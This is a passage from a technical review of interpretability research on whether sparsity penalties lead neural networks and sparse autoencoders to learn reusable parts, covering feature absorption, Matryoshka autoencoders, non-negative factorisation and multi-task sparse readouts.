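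They also tested description length on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained sparse autoencoders that differed in number of latents and L0 but had about the same reconstruction error. The autoencoder with the shortest description learned latents that looked like pen strokes, which could occur in several digits. Denser, narrower autoencoders learned small fragments, while sparser, wider ones learned latents that looked almost like whole digits. Beyond a certain point, then, increasing sparsity and the number of latents together led to less sharing. However, this evidence comes from inspecting a sample of latents, and they did not count how many digits each latent was active on.

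Ayonrinde and colleagues compared an existing sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 with two extremes. The autoencoder, which has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, takes 1,405 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) with B = 7. Sending the model's 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. They report 13,993 bits for a local code with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, but their formula gives only about 2,006. Even with the lower figure, the autoencoder still has the shortest description, though by a much smaller margin. It also loses some information that the other two keep.

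### Parts from non-negative sums

Some methods recover shared parts without any sparsity penalty. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) describes each image as a weighted sum of templates, with no negative pixel values or weights, so one template cannot subtract what another adds. *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden) gives conditions under which the true parts are the only solution.

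Donoho and Stodden prove that any exact non-negative factorisation of a set of images recovers the true parts, apart from their order and scale, if the images meet certain conditions. Each image must be a non-negative sum of P parts, each of which takes one of A positions. Each part in each position must have a pixel that is on only when that part is in that position. The data must contain all combinations of positions, and the number of templates must be exactly A × P.

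The coloured shapes fit this pattern if colours and shapes add as vectors, with P = 2, A = 10 and 20 templates. A non-negative template can help build a red square only if it contains only red, square or both, because no other template could remove the excess. If there is no template for red alone, each of the ten red objects needs its own pair template. Twenty templates are too few for that, so each colour and each shape must have its own template. The same reasoning excludes the 19-unit code that replaces circles with other shapes, because it relies on subtraction.

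Donoho and Stodden tested the theorem on Swimmer, a set of 256 small images of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. An existing NMF program recovered the 16 combinations of limb and position. But traces of the figure's torso, which is the same in every image, appeared in several of the limb templates. *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) explains that this happens because the torso's pixels can be divided among the limbs in infinitely many ways without changing any image, whereas the solution is unique if the torso is removed.

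The number of templates also matters, because non-negativity did not produce clean parts when there were more than needed. In *Sum-of-norms regularized Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2024), plain NMF with 50 templates on the same images mixed limbs with torsos and represented the same leg more than once.

Photographs of real classes break most of these conditions. If birds differed in five attributes with ten values each, 200 species would cover at most 0.2% of the 100,000 possible combinations. Parts that every bird has, such as a beak, behave like the torso. Pixels also do not add up in the required way, because a photograph of a red square is not the sum of a picture of redness and a picture of a square. The theorem could still apply to a hidden layer in which colours and shapes do add up, but the missing combinations would still be a problem.

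### Non-negative activity at low energy

In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) try to explain why single neurons in the brain often respond to a single property. Their theory assumes that activity cannot be negative and that the network minimises energy, defined as the average sum of squared activations. In the red-square example, two part units use the same energy as one conjunction unit. Non-negativity breaks this kind of tie when the properties vary continuously.

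Suppose two independent factors, such as an object's size and brightness, each vary between −a and a around their averages. A unit that responds to 0.8 × size + 0.6 × brightness would fall to −1.4a for the smallest and darkest object. To stay non-negative, it needs a constant baseline of 1.4a, which adds 1.96a² to its energy. Two separate units with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 need baselines of 0.8a and 0.6a, which add only 0.64a² + 0.36a² = a². The rest of the energy is the same. In general, a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ uses 2a²|w₁||w₂| more energy than two separate units with those weights, so the arrangement with the least energy never mixes independent factors.

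The theorem needs a further condition, because otherwise the network could save energy by switching every unit off. One version fixes the total variance of the activations. Another requires the units to reconstruct the data exactly, using readout weights of a fixed overall size.

A correction to the published theorem limits it to activations that are a linear function of the factors. Whittington and colleagues give a counterexample with four units that each respond to a mixture of two factors and output zero when that mixture is negative. These units reconstruct the data perfectly with half the energy of the best linear code. Units that output zero below a threshold are standard in modern networks, so the theorem doesn't cover those networks and the evidence for them is experimental. In the experiments, networks with the constraints, including deep networks, separated independent factors.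 When the inputs were a non-linear function of the factors, only the later layers separated them.

When Whittington and colleagues trained the same kind of network with sparsity penalties of various strengths on the activations, the units still mixed the factors. They explain this geometrically. The L1 penalty is constant along the sides of a diamond whose corners lie on the axes. Two independent, evenly distributed factors fill a square, which fits best inside the diamond when it is rotated by 45 degrees, and this rotation mixes the factors as much as possible. Sparsity penalties on the weights did not separate the factors either.

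Whittington and colleagues prove that when exactly one of several categories is present at a time, each unit in the lowest-energy code represents at most one category. In a simulation with six categories, both the energy constraints and a sparsity penalty produced such a code. If the categories are the classes of a classifier, this is the local code, so the same pressure that separates factors also separates classes. However, the proof assumes that the patterns for different categories are at right angles to each other, which excludes shared parts, such as stripes in the patterns for both a zebra and a tiger.

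### Which combinations have to occur

Real parts are rarely independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, replaced the assumption of independence with an exact condition on which combinations of parts occur. They studied linear codes that have non-negative activations, reconstruct the parts perfectly and keep both activations and weights small.

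The condition follows from the baseline calculation. If b₁ and b₂ are the baselines of two separate units and b is the baseline of a unit that mixes the same factors, then for uncorrelated factors mixing saves energy when

b² < b₁² + b₂²

If the data contain an object that is both the smallest and the darkest possible, the mixed unit's baseline b equals b₁ + b₂ and mixing never saves energy. If small objects are never dark, the mixed unit needs a smaller baseline and may use less energy than separate units. For two equally weighted factors between −1 and 1, the baselines of separate units add 2 to the energy. The mixed unit uses less energy if the sum of the factors always stays above −√2 (about −1.41) instead of reaching −2.

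Dorrell and colleagues prove that the optimal code represents the factors in separate units if all combinations of their extreme values occur, however strongly the factors are correlated. The exact condition is somewhat weaker. The data, plotted as points, must surround an ellipse whose shape depends on the lowest value of each factor and on the correlations between factors. In one of their examples, removing a single data point was enough to change the optimal code from separate units to mixed ones.

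This condition is closer to real classes than full sampling or independence. For two parts that are either present or absent, it is enough that the data contain images with neither part, with each part alone and with both. Beaks and feathers can occur together almost all the time and still have separate units, as long as some images show a beak without feathers, as on a turtle, and others show feathers without a beak.

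The condition fails if no image shows a beak without feathers. The calculated saving comes from a unit that responds to feathers only when there is no beak. This unit resembles the latent for animals that are not birds, so a part that occurs only with another part causes a problem under both energy and L0, even though they are different costs.

The condition also assumes perfect reconstruction, so in theory a few exceptions, such as turtles, keep two parts separate as well as many would. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some reconstruction error, very rare combinations did not affect the code. Real networks always make some errors, so exceptions have to be reasonably common to keep the parts separate.

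Dorrell and colleagues also tested the idea on networks that the theory doesn't cover. In one experiment, each image had a single bright pixel, and the network had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position, out of nine, within that region. With non-negative activations and penalties on energy and weights, the hidden layer had separate units for region and position. When they removed the corners of the nine-by-nine grid of region-position combinations, the units became mixed. Removing the diagonal did not have this effect, and correlations that kept the corners caused less mixing than removing the corners did. An autoencoder trained on realistic computer-generated images showed the same pattern.

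These results fit the claim that networks can learn reusable parts, but the pixel experiment used separate labels for region and position. A classifier usually has only one label per image. If the 81 combinations had been 81 classes, the labels would not have separated the two factors.

### From superposition to sparse codes

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *From superposition to sparse codes*, that ordinary classifiers already contain the parts and that sparsity is only needed to find them. They base this on two existing bodies of theory.

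The theory builds on a 2024 theorem by Reizinger and colleagues. The theorem assumes that hidden properties of the world, called latent variables, generate the images, and that the network has learned to classify these images as well as possible. Under further assumptions about how classes relate to the latent variables, the network's representation is a linear function of those variables. A single unit may still respond to both "red" and "square", but each property contributes a fixed vector, and the representation is the sum of these vectors.

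Klindt and colleagues illustrate this with a vision model. The sum of its representations of an elephant and a pink ball was close to its representation of an image containing both. They report that ten further examples support the result, and that it does not hold for raw pixels. Ten examples is a small sample, and an elephant beside a ball is an easier case than a red square, where the colour and shape belong to the same object.

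The next step uses compressed sensing, a theory of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. If at most K of N latent variables are active at a time, a layer with M dimensions preserves enough information to recover them when M is larger than about

K × log(N ÷ K)

up to a constant factor. For the coloured shapes, K is 2 and N is 20, which gives about 4.6. So, ignoring the constant, a layer with five dimensions could hold all 20 colours and shapes in superposition. For 25,000 latent variables with 65 active, the formula gives about 390 dimensions, roughly half the width of GPT-2's layers.

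That formula applies when the vectors of the latent variables are known. In practice, researchers have to learn them from the network's activations by sparse coding with an L1 penalty. Sparse coding can recover the colours and shapes with 20 dictionary vectors, but with 100 it can give every pair its own vector and lower L1 from 2 to 1.41, as with the red square. The argument therefore works only if the dictionary has about as many vectors as there are latent variables, and nobody knows that number for photographs. Fumero and colleagues report the same limit for sparsity in the readout.

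Klindt and colleagues point out several gaps in their own account. The theorem about classifiers assumes as many dimensions as latent variables, but in superposition there are fewer dimensions. It also assumes that the latent variables are dense, while compressed sensing needs them to be sparse. Sparse autoencoders also fall short, because their encoders are too simple to recover sparse codes as well as the theory allows. Finally, simple addition does not preserve which properties belong together, so a blue triangle with a red square has the same sum as a blue square with a red triangle. A conjunction unit for "red square" would tell these two scenes apart, so a network that has to distinguish them would benefit from learning one.

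Klindt and colleagues suggest checking whether sparse coding has found the right features by measuring how easily people can interpret them. The studies they review show large improvements in interpretability. In Murphy and colleagues' intruder test with words, accuracy rose from 46% for a dense code to 92% for a sparse, non-negative one. Klindt and colleagues assume that true features are easier to interpret than weighted sums of them, so a unit for elephants should score higher than a unit for elephants and balls. Measuring interpretability can expose polysemantic units, but it cannot distinguish a part from a conjunction, because a unit for red squares is as easy to interpret as a unit for red.

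## Experiments on data whose parts are known

In theory, a sparsity penalty leads to shared parts only if the network has few units to spare and the parts occur in enough different combinations. Researchers can test this on data they generate themselves, because they know which parts each input contains and can compare those parts with the learned units. Most of these experiments use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so they are about sparse activity. Others use one network trained on many tasks and limit how many features each task may use, which is sparse readout.

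### Composed features in a small toy model

In the forum post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) studied almost the smallest possible version of the coloured shapes. Their data have two pairs of features, which can stand for red and blue and for square and circle. Every input contains one feature from each pair, each with a strength between 0 and 1. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, with red and blue in opposite directions along one axis and square and circle in opposite directions along the other. Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on these two-dimensional activations and checked whether the latents pointed along the axes.

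The SAEs mostly did not find the original features. When the two features in an input always had the same strength, the SAEs tended to learn diagonal directions, which represent pairs such as "red square". Only one of five training runs found even one original feature, and changing the learning rate or penalty strength did not solve the problem. When the two strengths varied independently, almost all the SAEs learned the four pairs, and more cleanly than before.

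The L1 penalty explains part of this. The table gives the mean L1 norm that each code needs for perfect reconstruction, assuming that latents have unit-length vectors and that colour and shape vectors are orthogonal.

| Data | Latents for single features | Latents for pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Two features, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 75% of inputs with one feature, 25% with two | 0.63 | 0.77 |

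In the first two rows, learning the pairs gives a lower penalty, so the SAEs learned what they were trained to learn. The last row is from a further experiment, in which Anders and colleagues let three quarters of the inputs contain only one feature. There, learning the single features gives a lower penalty. More of the SAEs did learn them, but many still learned pairs, and no choice of learning rate and penalty was reliably better. The penalty can't explain those failures, so they probably come from training that stopped at a poor solution. Demian Till, whose earlier post had prompted the study, similarly commented on the post that very few of the SAEs in the equal-strength experiment came close to the best solution, even by their own training objective. He suspected that two dimensions left them too few parameters to escape from local minima.

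Other commenters questioned whether the SAEs had failed. If red and square always occur with equal strength, every data point lies on a diagonal, and nothing in the data indicates that the axes are the true features. Anders accepted this for the equal-strength data and concluded that the SAE "isn't really learning 'composed features'" there. The objection is weaker when the strengths are independent, because the data then fill a square with sides parallel to the original axes, and a method that looks for independent directions can recover those axes. L1 yields the diagonals instead, for the geometric reason that Whittington and colleagues gave.

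Anders and colleagues also tried a proposed remedy, an extra penalty on the cosine similarity between latents, which measures how closely their directions agree. It did not help, because the four diagonals are at the same angles to each other as the four axes, which makes the penalty the same for both solutions. In one version of the penalty, two latents sometimes collapsed onto the same direction and stayed there, because rotating one of them away would have raised the penalty before lowering it.

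The main limitation of the study is its small size. Two sets of n features contain 2n features and form n² pairs, and for n = 2 both numbers are four. Four latents are therefore enough to represent either all the features or all the pairs, whereas a shortage of latents would favour features that several pairs share. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to find the true features when n is large, because each pair is then rare. They were less sure about cases where a few features nearly always occur together, which could cause the same problem even in a large model.

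### Conjunctions that the network makes itself

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) describe the same problem in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, using the example of a "red triangle". They credit the point to *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Wattenberg and Viégas (2024). The survey also gives another reason to expect such latents, one that does not depend on the sparsity penalty.

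Wattenberg and Viégas, like Klindt and colleagues, point out that adding vectors does not record how the things the vectors represent are related, such as whether a duck is sitting on a capybara or the other way round. One way for a network to record this is to multiply the vector for one role by a fixed matrix before adding it, which gives x + Ay instead of x + y. An SAE trained on these sums would probably find each feature twice, as v and as Av. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. Someone counting reuse would then see one concept as two latents, each active in only one role.

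A network could also multiply the two vectors, which creates a separate direction for each pair of features. With m features, there are then up to m² directions for an SAE to find. A latent for "red triangle" would then accurately describe the network, because the network would have a direction for that combination. Many combinations might be too rare for the SAE to learn. For example, Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that an SAE with latents for "inspiring" and "architecture" could lack one for "inspiring architecture".

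They point to one suggestive case in a real language model, where earlier researchers had found a latent for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. This fits their argument and the sparsity explanation equally well. They describe their arguments as conjectural and call for tests on artificial data whose features combine in known ways. Until someone runs these tests, we can't tell whether a conjunction latent found in a trained network comes from the SAE or from the network itself.

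### Absorption in four features

Red and square can each occur without the other, but many real features are hierarchical. Every bird is an animal, for example, and the word "short" always starts with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested what an SAE does with a general "parent" feature and a specific "child" feature that occurs only when the parent does.

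Each of four features had its own direction in a 50-dimensional space. The directions were at right angles to each other and had length one. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 were each present in 5%. Each input was the sum of its features' directions. The SAE had four latents, one for each feature, and was trained on 100 million inputs with an L1 penalty.

When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. Chanin and colleagues then changed one thing. Feature 1 was still present in 5% of inputs, but only in inputs that also contained feature 0. The latents for features 2 and 3 were still perfect, while the other two changed:

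- The latent for feature 0 was active only when feature 0 was present without feature 1.
- The latent for feature 1 was active at the right times, but its vector was now the sum of features 0 and 1.

Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. The child's latent now includes the parent's direction, so the parent's latent can stay inactive whenever the child is present. Reconstruction is still perfect, and the mean number of active latents for the two features falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

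Their proof describes absorption as a matter of degree, δ, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). When both features are present, the child's latent supplies a fraction δ of the parent, and the parent's latent has an activation of only 1 − δ. The expected L1 for the two latents is

L1 = p(both) × (2 − δ) + p(parent only)

Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so the best δ depends only on the L1 penalty, which is lowest at δ = 1. In the toy model, L1 falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Part of this drop occurs because the proof lets the child's vector grow longer as δ increases, which lowers L1 by itself. If all vectors must have length one, complete absorption still lowers L1, but only to 0.27.

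This result is stronger evidence against the claim about shared parts than the one with coloured pairs, because this SAE had no spare latents. It had one latent per feature and had represented all four features correctly when they were independent. Having no spare latents therefore does not preserve a general feature if the data never contain the child without the parent. This agrees with the condition that Dorrell and colleagues derived for a different objective, under which a part that occurs only with another part doesn't get a clean unit of its own.

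Adding the missing combination helped only partly. Chanin and colleagues let feature 1 occur without feature 0 in 5% of its appearances. The parent's latent now stayed on when both features were present, but with an activation of 0.67 instead of 1. The child's latent supplied the remaining third. As a result, the reconstruction wrongly included some of the parent on inputs with only the child. This error remained after training because such inputs were rare.

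Absorption also became partial when the strength of feature 0 varied. When both features had a strength of 1, the parent's latent had an activation of 0.22. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, its latent did not activate. The child's latent always supplied about 0.78 of the parent, and the parent's latent added whatever was missing. A researcher who looked only at the parent's latent would see it respond strongly to the parent in most inputs, weakly in some and not at all in others, without any obvious reason.

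### The first letters of words

To find out whether absorption happens in language models, Chanin and colleagues chose a general feature with known right answers, the first letter of a word. Many words share each letter, and the language model Gemma-2-2B can name a word's first letter when prompted with a few examples. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations and compared it with the most similar latent in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

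The latents often looked like letter detectors, but none of the SAEs matched the probes. In one SAE, latent 6510 responds to words that start with S and has an F1 score of 0.81 (1 would mean no false alarms and no misses). But it does not activate on the word "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead.

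An ablation confirmed that latent 1085 had taken over representing the letter S. Setting it to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the answer "S", and no other latent had a comparable effect. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent's vector, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. That direction's component in the vector is only about a fifth as large as in latent 6510's, but latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 normally is on S words, so it contributed about as much of the direction.

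Thousands of words could share the feature "starts with S", while the single word "short" is much like a class. The SAE stores the shared feature once for most words and again inside a latent specific to "short". The common practice of inspecting the images or words that most strongly activate a latent would not reveal this, because absorption shows up only in cases where the latent should be active but isn't.

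Chanin and colleagues measured how common this is with an absorption rate, the share of words the probe classifies correctly for which

- all the main latents for the letter are silent,
- one other latent has by far the largest effect on the answer, and
- that latent's vector contains some of the letter's direction.

Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the study on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in SAEs with fewer active latents and in SAEs with more latents overall. Both trends go against the simple form of the claim that more sparsity means more sharing. The measure is conservative because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents together absorb a feature. It covers only the first 18 of the model's 26 layers, because by the later layers the model has already moved information about the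 letter to another position in the text.

They distinguish absorption from ordinary feature splitting, in which a general latent divides into specific ones that together cover all its cases. One SAE, for example, has a latent for words with a lowercase L and another for words with a capital L. Splitting also reduces reuse and was likewise more frequent in sparser SAEs. But a researcher who finds both latents can still recover the general feature, whereas absorption leaves exceptions scattered among latents for individual words.

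### Too few or too many active latents

Absorption lowers L0, but raising L0 by allowing more active latents created the opposite problem in the first-letter test. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents had high precision and low recall. Nearly every word that activated the S latent started with S, but many S words did not activate it. In SAEs with a high L0, the letter latents had high recall and low precision, so the S latent activated on more of the S words but also on words with other first letters.

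These errors have opposite effects on a measure of reuse. A low L0 makes a shared feature look more class-specific than it is, while a high L0 makes a latent active on more kinds of input, which would raise its class entropy even though the extra activity is not a sign of a shared part. Researchers who found more reuse at a higher L0 would therefore need to check precision before drawing any conclusion.

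No single L0 was best. Averaged over letters, the cleanest latents came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and about 50 to 100 in the second. Rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0 available, while some others did best at 30 to 50. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating the averages as optimal. They also tried to change the model's answer by switching off the correct letter's latent and switching on another letter's. This worked best with an L0 of 75 to 150 and with the narrower SAEs. Even then, the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others, as one would expect if some words have their own copy of the letter's feature.

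Some SAEs have no L1 penalty and set L0 directly. In a BatchTopK SAE, the researcher chooses a number k, and the SAE keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of inputs, so that an average of k latents are active per input. Chanin and colleagues found absorption here too, in a toy model with 12 features and k = 2. The parent was present in 40% of inputs, the child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten features in 15% of inputs. From these numbers one can work out how many active latents each solution needs:

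correct latents: 0.40 + 0.24 + 10 × 0.15 = 2.14

complete absorption: 0.40 + 10 × 0.15 = 1.90

The limit of 2 was slightly too low for an SAE with correct latents but high enough for one with absorption. The experiment therefore shows that even a slightly too strict limit can cause absorption, but it does not show whether absorption would also occur with a limit above 2.14. A researcher can calculate the right limit for a toy model but not for a language model, because nobody knows how many features are present in a language model's activations at a time.

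### Matryoshka autoencoders

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to prevent absorption by changing what the latents must reconstruct. The latents have a fixed order, and the SAE has to reconstruct its input several times, using only the first m₁ latents, then the first m₂, and so on up to all of them. As *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) writes it, the reconstruction from the first m latents is

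x̂(m) = D₀:ₘ z₀:ₘ + b

where z₀:ₘ are the activations of those latents, D₀:ₘ are their vectors and b is a constant. Training adds up the errors of all these reconstructions. The first latents contribute to every reconstruction, so they need to be useful on many inputs, while later ones can specialise.

The four-feature toy model shows why this works against absorption. Suppose the smallest group contains only the parent's latent, and the child's latent comes later. If the parent's latent is silent when both features are present, the smallest reconstruction contains neither feature, and its squared error is 2. If the parent's latent is active, only the child is missing and the error is 1. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the error on each such input, while it lowers the L1 term by at most 1 times the penalty's weight, which was 0.00003 in that experiment.

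A small first group has the same effect as a shortage of units. For the coloured shapes, a first group of 20 latents can reconstruct every picture only by representing colours and shapes separately, even if the whole SAE has thousands of latents. When later latents represent particular pairs, the "red" latent cannot be turned off without damaging the first reconstruction. But this protection depends on the group sizes. A first group of 100 latents could hold every pair, and if a parent and child start in the same group, the SAE can still reduce activity through absorption.

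*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a test on artificial data whose features form a known hierarchy. The Matryoshka SAE's latents matched the true features, and the latents for parent features stayed active whichever child feature was present. In an ordinary SAE trained on the same data, the latents for parent and child features had similar vectors, which indicates absorption.

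The improvement in real language models is substantial but incomplete. Martin-Linares and Ling cite results on Gemma-2-2B from SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, in which Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption, splitting and composition than other types, with competitive reconstruction. They also ranked at or near the top in removing a chosen concept from the model's activations. But latents within a group can still be redundant or represent combinations of features, and retraining the SAE can produce different latents.

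Martin-Linares and Ling looked for latents that stay useful across training runs. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents, scored those in its smallest group by their effect on the language model's predictions, and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total score. They then fixed the input weights of these latents, reset everything else and trained again. After seven rounds, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two. New SAEs built around these 197 latents did better on several SAEBench tests.

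Sparse activity did not select what looks like a small vocabulary of widely reused features. During these rounds, Martin-Linares and Ling exempted the core latents from the limit on active latents, so a core latent could be active on every word. They did this to keep competition for places from distorting the scores, and their main results also use an exempt core. The rounds were also not fully independent, because each started with the input weights of the latents chosen in the round before.

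### Many tasks on one set of features

To study feature reuse, Fumero and colleagues train a shared network on many small classification tasks, each with its own linear head. Both of their penalties apply to the weights of these heads, so the sparsity is in the readout weights, not the activations.

Fumero and colleagues need both a sparsity penalty, on the size of the weights, and a sharing penalty, on the entropy of feature use, because the sparsity penalty alone cannot remove duplicate features. Suppose two tasks depend on an object's size, and the network has two identical size features. If each task uses a different one, each feature has half the total weight and the sharing penalty is log 2, or 0.69. If both tasks use the same one, the sharing penalty is 0. The sparsity penalty is the same in both cases.

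Training alternates between two steps. First, the heads learn to solve a batch of tasks under both penalties. Then the shared network changes so that these heads make fewer errors on other images from the same tasks. The penalties therefore affect the features indirectly, by favouring features that sparse heads can use.

Fumero and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, the tasks contain enough information to recover the underlying factors. Their proposition assumes that

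- the factors are independent of each other,
- a smooth function with a smooth inverse turns the factors into images,
- each task depends on only some of the factors, with no duplicates, and
- the tasks vary enough that, for each factor, two tasks may share only that factor, or only one of them may use it.

If the proof's assumptions hold and data are unlimited, it is possible to find a representation in which each feature is a function of a single factor. The proof does not give a method for finding this representation or show that the two penalties will succeed. Fumero and colleagues say that real data probably violate the assumptions.

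The experiments tested the penalties on dSprites, a set of computer-generated images of simple shapes that vary in size, position and other known factors. A typical task was to decide whether an image shows a big object on the left. In the most informative experiment, 18 tasks each depended on two of three factors, and the network had six features, twice as many as it needed. Other factors could correlate with the right answer by accident, as often happens in real data. The DCI score, from 0 to 100, measures how well single features match single factors.

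| Penalties | DCI |
|---|---|
| None | 27.8 |
| Sparsity only | 71.9 |
| Sparsity and sharing | 98.8 |

Sparsity alone produced about 44 of the 71 points of improvement. The heads picked out the right factors for each task, but some factors were split over several features or duplicated. The sharing penalty removed most of this splitting and duplication. DCI rose with the penalty's weight across 15 models with weights from 0 to 0.2 (correlation 0.95). Above 0.25, the features collapsed into a few clusters, and the factors were no longer clearly separated. More sharing therefore helps only up to a point, beyond which tasks share features even when they depend on different factors.

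Fumero and colleagues also tested a broader mix of tasks on four datasets. The two penalties together raised DCI on all four, though the features were less completely separated. DCI rose from 16.6 to 69.9 on dSprites and from 16.5 to 55.8 on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on every dataset. A network can evidently solve the tasks about equally well with mixed features and with separate ones, so high accuracy is weak evidence of how the features are organised.

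Each label depended on one or two factors, and different tasks combined the factors in different ways. This gave the network a great deal of help that a classifier with one label per image doesn't get. The results show that a sparse readout can produce shared features when the tasks share factors. This finding is narrower than the claim that sparse activations make a single classifier reuse features across classes.

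### Unseen combinations of tasks

Fumero and colleagues also tested whether the features could be reused in more complicated tasks. They trained two networks, one with the penalties and one without, on tasks that depended on at most two factors. They then tested both networks on tasks that depended on three, four or five factors, using 100 random tasks for each number of factors. The network with the penalties had a DCI of 59.4, compared with 29.4 for the other network, and was more accurate at all three levels.

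The new tasks combined factors in ways that the training tasks had not, but the images did not have to contain new combinations of properties, such as a red square when the network had never seen one. Each new task also had its own linear head, trained on labelled examples. The result therefore shows that a simple readout can recombine the features, but not that the features respond correctly to an unfamiliar object.

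The Waterbirds dataset comes closer to that kind of test. Its photographs show land birds and waterbirds against backgrounds of land or water, and most training images pair a bird with its usual background. Compared with ordinary training, the penalties raised accuracy from 68.5% to 85% for waterbirds on land and from 52% to 73% for land birds on water. The gains were small on the usual pairings, where ordinary training already reached 93% or more. These results fit the idea that the network separated the bird from the background, but accuracy alone can't confirm that it did.

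### Sparsity without a sharing penalty

Lachapelle and colleagues developed a closely related method at about the same time, with sparse heads but no penalty to encourage sharing. Their theory shows that sparse heads are enough to identify the factors if the number of features equals the number of factors. Fumero and colleagues describe their own proposition as a corollary of this result with slightly weaker assumptions. They also say that their score of 71.9 with sparsity alone is roughly what Lachapelle and colleagues' method achieves.

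The comparison is not entirely even, because the 71.9 comes from Fumero and colleagues' own network without the sharing penalty. That network had six features for three factors, a case the sparsity-only theory does not cover. With three features there would have been no room for duplicates, and the gap might have been much smaller. However, Fumero and colleagues report that the sparsity-only method also does less well on real data, where the number of factors is unknown.

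The number of units thus matters for both sparse activity and sparse readouts, but too many units cause a different failure in each. An SAE with too many latents can represent combinations of factors. With a sparse readout, having too many features allows different heads to use different copies of the same factor.

### Supplying the parts in advance

A more direct solution is to specify the parts in advance. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* describes a method that needs a list of concepts, such as "blond hair", "blue eyes" and "on horseback", and a record of which concepts each training example contains. The researchers used such a list to write roughly 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, then trained the autoencoder to reconstruct the generator's internal representation of each prompt.

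Each concept has its own block of ten numbers. If a prompt contains the concept, the block takes learned values that are the same for every such prompt. Otherwise, the block is zero. The labels already determine which blocks are active, so there is no L1 penalty, and the code is sparse and shared by design. The experiment therefore cannot show that sparsity leads to sharing, but it can test whether a code with shared parts handles new combinations.

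A concept's block has the same values every time, so the decoder adds the same vector to the representation whenever the concept is present. The main version of the model is therefore equivalent to a linear regression on the concept labels, and one number per concept would work as well as ten.

To test recombination, the researchers left certain combinations out of the training prompts. For example, no prompt described a girl on a boat with a cap and a gun who had both blond hair and blue eyes. They took the code for a brown-haired, blue-eyed girl in that setting, replaced the "brown hair" block with the "blond hair" block, and generated an image. They inspected more than 50 images by eye, and the hair had changed colour in all of them. If the images were independent trials, a failure rate above about 6% would be unlikely.

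The researchers acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case, because the prompt representation may already store it as a simple direction. Given the equivalence to linear regression, the swap can work only if "blond hair" adds roughly the same vector in every setting. If so, Stable Diffusion's text encoder had already separated hair colour from the rest of the scene, and the supervised autoencoder only had to find the direction. The edits also sometimes changed other parts of the image.

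## Networks trained with sparse hidden activity

The most direct test is to keep most hidden units inactive throughout training and then look at what each unit has learned. The network gets no list of parts, so any parts shared across classes must come from the data, the architecture or the limit on activity.

### How training keeps units inactive

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which is how much the error would change if the weight changed slightly. Common methods of making activity sparse differ in the gradients that reach active and inactive units.

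| Method | What the researcher sets | Effect on an active unit | Effect on an inactive unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Weight of the penalty | Constant push towards zero | None |
| Target firing rate | Average activity of each unit | Push up or down, towards the target | The same push, if its activity is low but not exactly zero |
| TopK | Number of active units per input | Only the ordinary gradient from the task | None |
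| Threshold | Share of activations above the threshold | Only the ordinary gradient from the task | None |

An L1 penalty pushes every positive activation toward zero with the same strength, so it also shrinks the activations the network needs. Suppose a unit needs an activation of s to rebuild its part of the input, and training minimises ½(s − a)² + λa, where a is the unit's actual activation. The best value of a is s − λ, so with λ = 0.1 a unit that should be at 1 settles at 0.9. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives this shrinkage as one reason to use TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

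A target firing rate works on averages. If ρ is the target and r is the unit's actual average activity, the usual penalty is

ρ log(ρ ÷ r) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ) ÷ (1 − r))

With a target of 5%, the gradient with respect to r is +0.94 for a unit whose average activity is 20%, which lowers its activity, and −4.04 for a unit at 1%, which raises it. L1 never raises a unit's activity. But Makhzani and Frey (2014) object in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* that the target method works only for some targets and that its weight is hard to tune. The formula also fails if a unit's average activity exceeds 1, which can happen in most modern networks.

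TopK has the opposite weakness, because a unit that is never among the k strongest gets no gradient and stays "dead". In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) reduced this problem by starting with a large k and lowering it during training. Their winner-take-all method avoids it by ranking each unit's activations across a batch of inputs and keeping, for example, the top 5%, so every unit learns from every batch.

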